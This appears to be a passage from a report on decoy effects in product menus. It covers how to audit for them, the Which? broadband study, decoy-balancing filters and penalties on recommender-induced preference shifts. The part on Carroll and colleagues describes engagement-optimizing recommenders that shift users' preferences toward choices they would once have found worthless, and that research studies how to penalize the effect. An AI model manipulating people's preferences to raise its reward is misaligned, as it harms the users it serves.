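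None of these studies showed people a decoy answer and then measured its effect on a model trained on their choices. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning people to see either two answers or the same two plus a slightly worse copy of one, then training a separate reward model on each group's choices. If the two models ranked the original pair differently, the researchers could check whether the extra answer had changed people's choices or only how the model combined them.

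## How can a choice set be tested for steering and built to avoid it?

A store can test whether showing blender D increases sales of blender B by hiding D from randomly chosen visitors. An auditor with thousands of menus to examine must first decide which products are worth hiding, then find enough visitors to distinguish a decoy's effect from chance.

### An audit in five steps

1. Save each menu as people saw it, including the order of the options and the attributes beside them. Record what each person picked, or that she left.
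2. List the dominated options, counting only the attributes shown. Those that still beat a third option on some attribute are suspected decoys.
3. Count how often the target comes from one particular seller, or earns a higher margin than the competitor.
4. Withhold a suspected decoy from a random half of visitors.
5. Compare the target's and the competitor's shares in the two groups.

A program can carry out the second step for a whole catalog, much as the DEJA-VU measure counts decoy pairs in search results, but this finds only opportunities for steering. The third step gives a first hint of a pattern. Suppose the higher-margin product is the target in 30 of 40 suspected decoys. If both products were equally likely to be the target, a count at least that high would occur in about one in 900 audits. Expensive products might dominate others more often for reasons unrelated to steering, though,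 so the auditor should also count decoys on pages filled at random from the same catalog.

In the fourth step, the auditor should assign each person, rather than each visit, to one menu, so that nobody sees both. The auditor should also leave D's place empty, because a good product there would attract buyers of its own. In the fifth step, the auditor should include visitors who bought nothing when calculating the shares, or the audit will miss a decoy that drives people away.

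Let p₁ be the target's share without the decoy and p₂ its share with it. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when the decoy has no effect, and the value 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

| Target's share without the decoy | Share with the decoy | People per group |
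|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% (the average gain at Duke) | 790 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 53.6% (the share in the experiment with stars) | 3,020 |
| 2.0% | 2.2% | 80,700 |

The decoy raises the target's share by a tenth in both the second row and the last, but the last row requires about 52 times as many people because so few visitors pick the target. The auditor can reduce that number by comparing only people who picked the target or the competitor. If the target rises from 2.0 to 2.2 percent while the competitor falls from 2.0 to 1.8, the target's share of those choices rises from 50 to 55 percent. Detecting that change requires 1,560 choices from about 39,000 visitors in each group. The result may mislead if the decoy also changes who buys, because the two groups of buyers are then not comparable.

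Testing many suspected decoys again raises the number of people needed. If 20 harmless products are each tested at the 5 percent significance level, on average one will look like a decoy by chance. Dividing that level by 20 prevents most false alarms, but each test then needs nearly twice as many people.

### What outsiders can test

A journalist or consumer group can save public price pages and list the dominated options. Outsiders rarely know a store's margins and can't hide a product from the store's customers, but they can build a copy of the page and recruit people to choose from it. If everyone has to pick one of a few options, shares are much closer to 50 percent, and about 3,100 people can be enough. This test shows how people respond to a decoy placed in front of them, but it doesn't show how many customers would notice the decoy on the real site.

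*Decoy offers and consumer choice*, by the British consumer organization Which?, describes an audit of this kind. The organization's researchers searched several industries for dominated offers and found them especially often in home broadband. In August 2023, for example, the provider Plusnet listed a Full Fibre 300 package that was slower than its Full Fibre 500 package but otherwise identical, including in price.

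The researchers then recruited 4,036 broadband customers, who each chose between pairs of packages until the researchers had identified their preferred speed. Later, each person saw that package again beside the next fastest one, which most had already turned down, with a decoy between them. The researchers excluded people who had already chosen the fastest package or had unusual response times. Among the rest, 17 percent of choices went to the faster, more expensive package, a switch that would cost £36 to £120 a year in real life. The figure was 24 percent with three options and a dominated decoy, and 11 percent with five options and a decoy that cost £1 less than the target.

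These figures probably overstate the effect, because no group made the second choice without a decoy. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, and since the package they first preferred was the slowest on the three-option menus, any switch had to be to a faster one. The first answers also leaned toward whichever pair of speeds people saw first, which suggests that many preferences weren't settled. A control group choosing again from the same two packages would have shown how much switching to expect without a decoy.

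### Balancing a recommendation list

A recommender can also check a list for decoy effects before anyone sees it. *Minimization of decoy effects in recommender result sets* (Teppan and Felfernig, 2012) describes a way to identify and reduce these effects on result pages, building on *Minimization of Product Utility Estimation Errors in Recommender Result Set Evaluations* (Teppan and Felfernig, 2009). *Impacts of Decoy Effects on the Decision Making Ability* (Teppan, Friedrich and Felfernig, 2010) defines decoy minimization as adding decoys that neutralize each other, so reducing the effects doesn't have to mean deleting products.

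The proceedings edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl (2011), *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems*, include a paper by Teppan and Felfernig that illustrates how to find the imbalance. They draw an arrow for each attribute on which one option beats another, then compare the number of arrows from the target and the competitor. The paper also outlines a planned filter that would calculate which items to remove or add. With the blenders, a simple version would work like this:

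1. Compare every pair of options on price and motor strength.
2. Give each option a point for every win and take one away for every loss.
3. Check whether an added option has given A or B a higher score than the other.
4. If so, remove the added option or add another that restores the balance.

Let E again be the $60 blender with a weaker motor than A's.

| Menu | A's score | B's score | D's score | E's score |
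|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| A, B and D | 0 | +1 | −1 | – |
| A, B, D and E | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Removing D or adding E makes A and B level again. In the slides *Consumer Decision Making and Configuration Systems*, Mandl, Felfernig and Teppan give a finer score that also counts the size of each difference and how much the attribute matters. They mention reducing a product's dominance as one use of the score, but also list pushing selected products as a possible effect of decoys. A store could use the same calculation for either purpose.

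Teppan and Felfernig report that a user study confirmed their approach. But equal scores don't guarantee that two decoys cancel out, since people may notice one decoy more or care more about its weakness. According to Mandl and colleagues, decoys can also help people decide faster and feel more confident, so balancing or removing them could leave some shoppers less sure of their choice. The 2012 study also examined whether minimizing decoys changes their effect on uncertainty.

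### What a filter misses

The 2011 workshop paper also reports a test using real savings accounts from an Austrian consumer website. Students imagined investing €10,000 and chose between account A, which paid 3.00 percent a year for two years, and account B, which paid 3.77 percent a year for four. The remaining groups also saw one of four other accounts.

| Added account | Intended target | Picked the added account | Target's relative share, before and after |
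|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75% for two years | A | 18% | 66% → 78% |
| 3.60% for four years | B | 4% | 34% → 50% |
| 2.25% for one year | A | 19% | 66% → 66% |
| 4.00% for five years | B | 33% | 34% → 44% |

Each group had only about 50 people, so even the 16-point rise could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). The choices of the added accounts are more useful here. Nine of 49 students picked one that paid 2.75 percent for two years, even though an available 3.00 percent account was better on rate and term. The researchers think they did so because the account came from Erste Bank, which had a better reputation than the bank offering A. A filter that compared only rates and terms would have removed an account that some people preferred.

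Counting more attributes prevents this mistake but misses more decoys. If attributes are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two products dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two attributes, 1 in 16 with five, and 1 in 512 with ten. A store could get D past a strict filter by including a free recipe booklet with it.

Extreme options are harder to deal with because they aren't dominated. The five-year account paid the highest rate, and a third of the students who saw it picked it. In a larger experiment from the same paper, with 535 valid sessions, people considered public bonds, gold and mixed funds. Adding shares, which had a higher return and more risk, significantly increased choices of mixed funds (p < 0.001). No investment was inferior on both risk and return, so a dominance filter would not have removed any of them.

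In the broadband experiment, Which? found some switching to the target even when the decoy was £1 cheaper than the target and so not dominated, although the missing control group limits this result too. The researchers warn that sellers could use such decoys to get around a ban on dominated ones.

A filter could look for poor value instead. Suppose A has a 600-watt motor, B has a 1,000-watt one, and D has a 700-watt one and costs $99. Moving from A to B costs 10 cents per extra watt, but moving from D to B costs only a third of a cent. The filter could flag D because the second rate is less than a tenth of the first. But the same rule would also flag some ordinary bulk discounts, and a seller who knew the threshold could price D to narrowly avoid being flagged.

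Removing D is also a decision about what people see. Jesse and Jannach note that almost every recommender shows only a subset of the available items, and one classification of nudges counts this as hiding. If a marketplace removed decoys that helped independent sellers but kept those that helped its own brand, the filter would steer people too. An auditor should therefore apply the third step of the audit to whatever a filter removes. Shoppers could also have a switch that restores the removed products.

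### Penalizing shifts in preferences

Designers could change the recommender's objective instead of checking each list. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders that change people's tastes over a series of recommendations. A system rewarded for long-term engagement might earn more reward by moving people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

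The researchers train a neural network on records of the lists people saw and what they chose. The network estimates each person's current preferences and predicts how those preferences would change under a different recommender. The researchers then compare the predicted preferences with two baselines, the person's initial preferences and the preferences the person would develop if shown random recommendations. They use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender.

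Let r(u) be the value of the item a person picks, judged by preferences u. The new objective adds up, over time, the expected value of

r(u now) + ν₁ × r(u at the start) + ν₂ × r(u under random recommendations)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the baselines count, and the experiments weighted all three terms equally. A recommender therefore scores lower if people like what they pick only because the recommender has changed their tastes.

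The experiments used simulated people whose true preferences the researchers knew. The researchers made these people choose more predictably in certain regions of preference space, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting their preferences into those regions. The table shows the average totals when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated people. A short-term recommender considers only the next choice.

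| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement from choices that people would have found worthless earlier. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but few companies would agree, since engagement fell by 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28.

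A real company wouldn't know its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained recommenders on the learned model of users. Under the true preferences, the three values added up to 15.52 for the recommender trained with the penalty and 3.36 for the one trained without it. The learned model estimated these totals at 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two recommenders correctly but gave the worse one more than twice its true total.

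This method would need changes to work for decoys. The researchers assume that people choose according to a form of logit, in which D can't change the ratio of B's share to A's. If shoppers moved to B because of D, the model would have to treat this as a change in their taste for motors. A decoy can also work on a single visit, so there may be no series of choices in which to detect a shift.

A closer equivalent would compare the displayed menu with a baseline menu, using B's lead over A as the measure. A program could maximize

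profit per buyer − λ × (size of the change in B's lead from the baseline menu)

With a pull of 0.8, D raises profit from 17.55 to 21.60 but changes the lead by 0.80, so the program would reject D if λ were above about 5.1. Adding blender C, which is as good as B, would raise profit to 20.96. Under logit, C takes the same fraction of buyers from A and B, so there is no penalty and the program could offer it.

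This penalty also has weaknesses. A cheap blender very similar to A would take most of its buyers from A and so change the lead, though it might be a useful alternative. An option that taught people something true about the market could incur the same penalty as a decoy. The program would also need random tests to estimate the change, and someone would have to choose the baseline. If the baseline menu already included D, keeping D would incur no penalty. Random menus, the closest match to the random recommender, would contain many decoys if the catalog did.

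### Separating recommendations from sales

A simpler change is to rank products by how well they suit the shopper, without considering profit margins. The program would then not be rewarded for moving someone from A to a more profitable B. But Jesse and Jannach point out that providers may try to balance value for consumers against their own profits, so ignoring margins would cost some of them money.

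Removing margins from the formula also isn't enough if the program uses past sales to learn what suits people. If D was always on the menu, a recommender trained on those sales would favor B even without profit data, unless it also learned from randomly varied menus.

Managers can also reintroduce the sales objective when they decide which version of the recommender to keep. If they repeatedly test versions that all rank by fit and adopt whichever earns more, they may end up selecting for decoys, just as a program trained on profit would. To keep the objectives apart, the team would have to judge new versions by something other than revenue, such as how often buyers return products or whether people make the same choice when D is absent. Sellers who write their own menus could still add decoys, so a marketplace would need to audit their listings as well.

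### Telling buyers about a decoy

Brief searches up to October 2026 found no experiment in which buyers were told that an option was a decoy and researchers measured whether they still moved to the target. The nearest evidence is indirect. In the Princeton bookstore, most of the chatbot's influence remained when products were labeled "Sponsored", but that influence came mainly from persuasive descriptions, not decoys. In the gasoline experiments, people often moved away from the target when they had time to revise a quick choice, which suggests that a chance to reconsider might help more than a label.

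It is also unclear who would need a warning most. The consumer group Which? found no clear differences between demographic groups in how often people switched to the target, though people in larger households and those who used their connection more heavily switched more often. They may have been more susceptible to the decoy or had better reasons to want a faster package.

A direct test would randomly assign people to see A and B, A and B with the decoy D, or all three with a note that the store had added D to make B look better. A fourth group should see A and B with the note's wording about the store's motives but without D, because distrust of the store could change choices by itself. If D raised B's share from 50 to 55 percent and the note halved that gain, detecting the note's effect would take about 6,200 people in each of the two groups that saw D, four times as many per group as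 detecting the decoy's effect.
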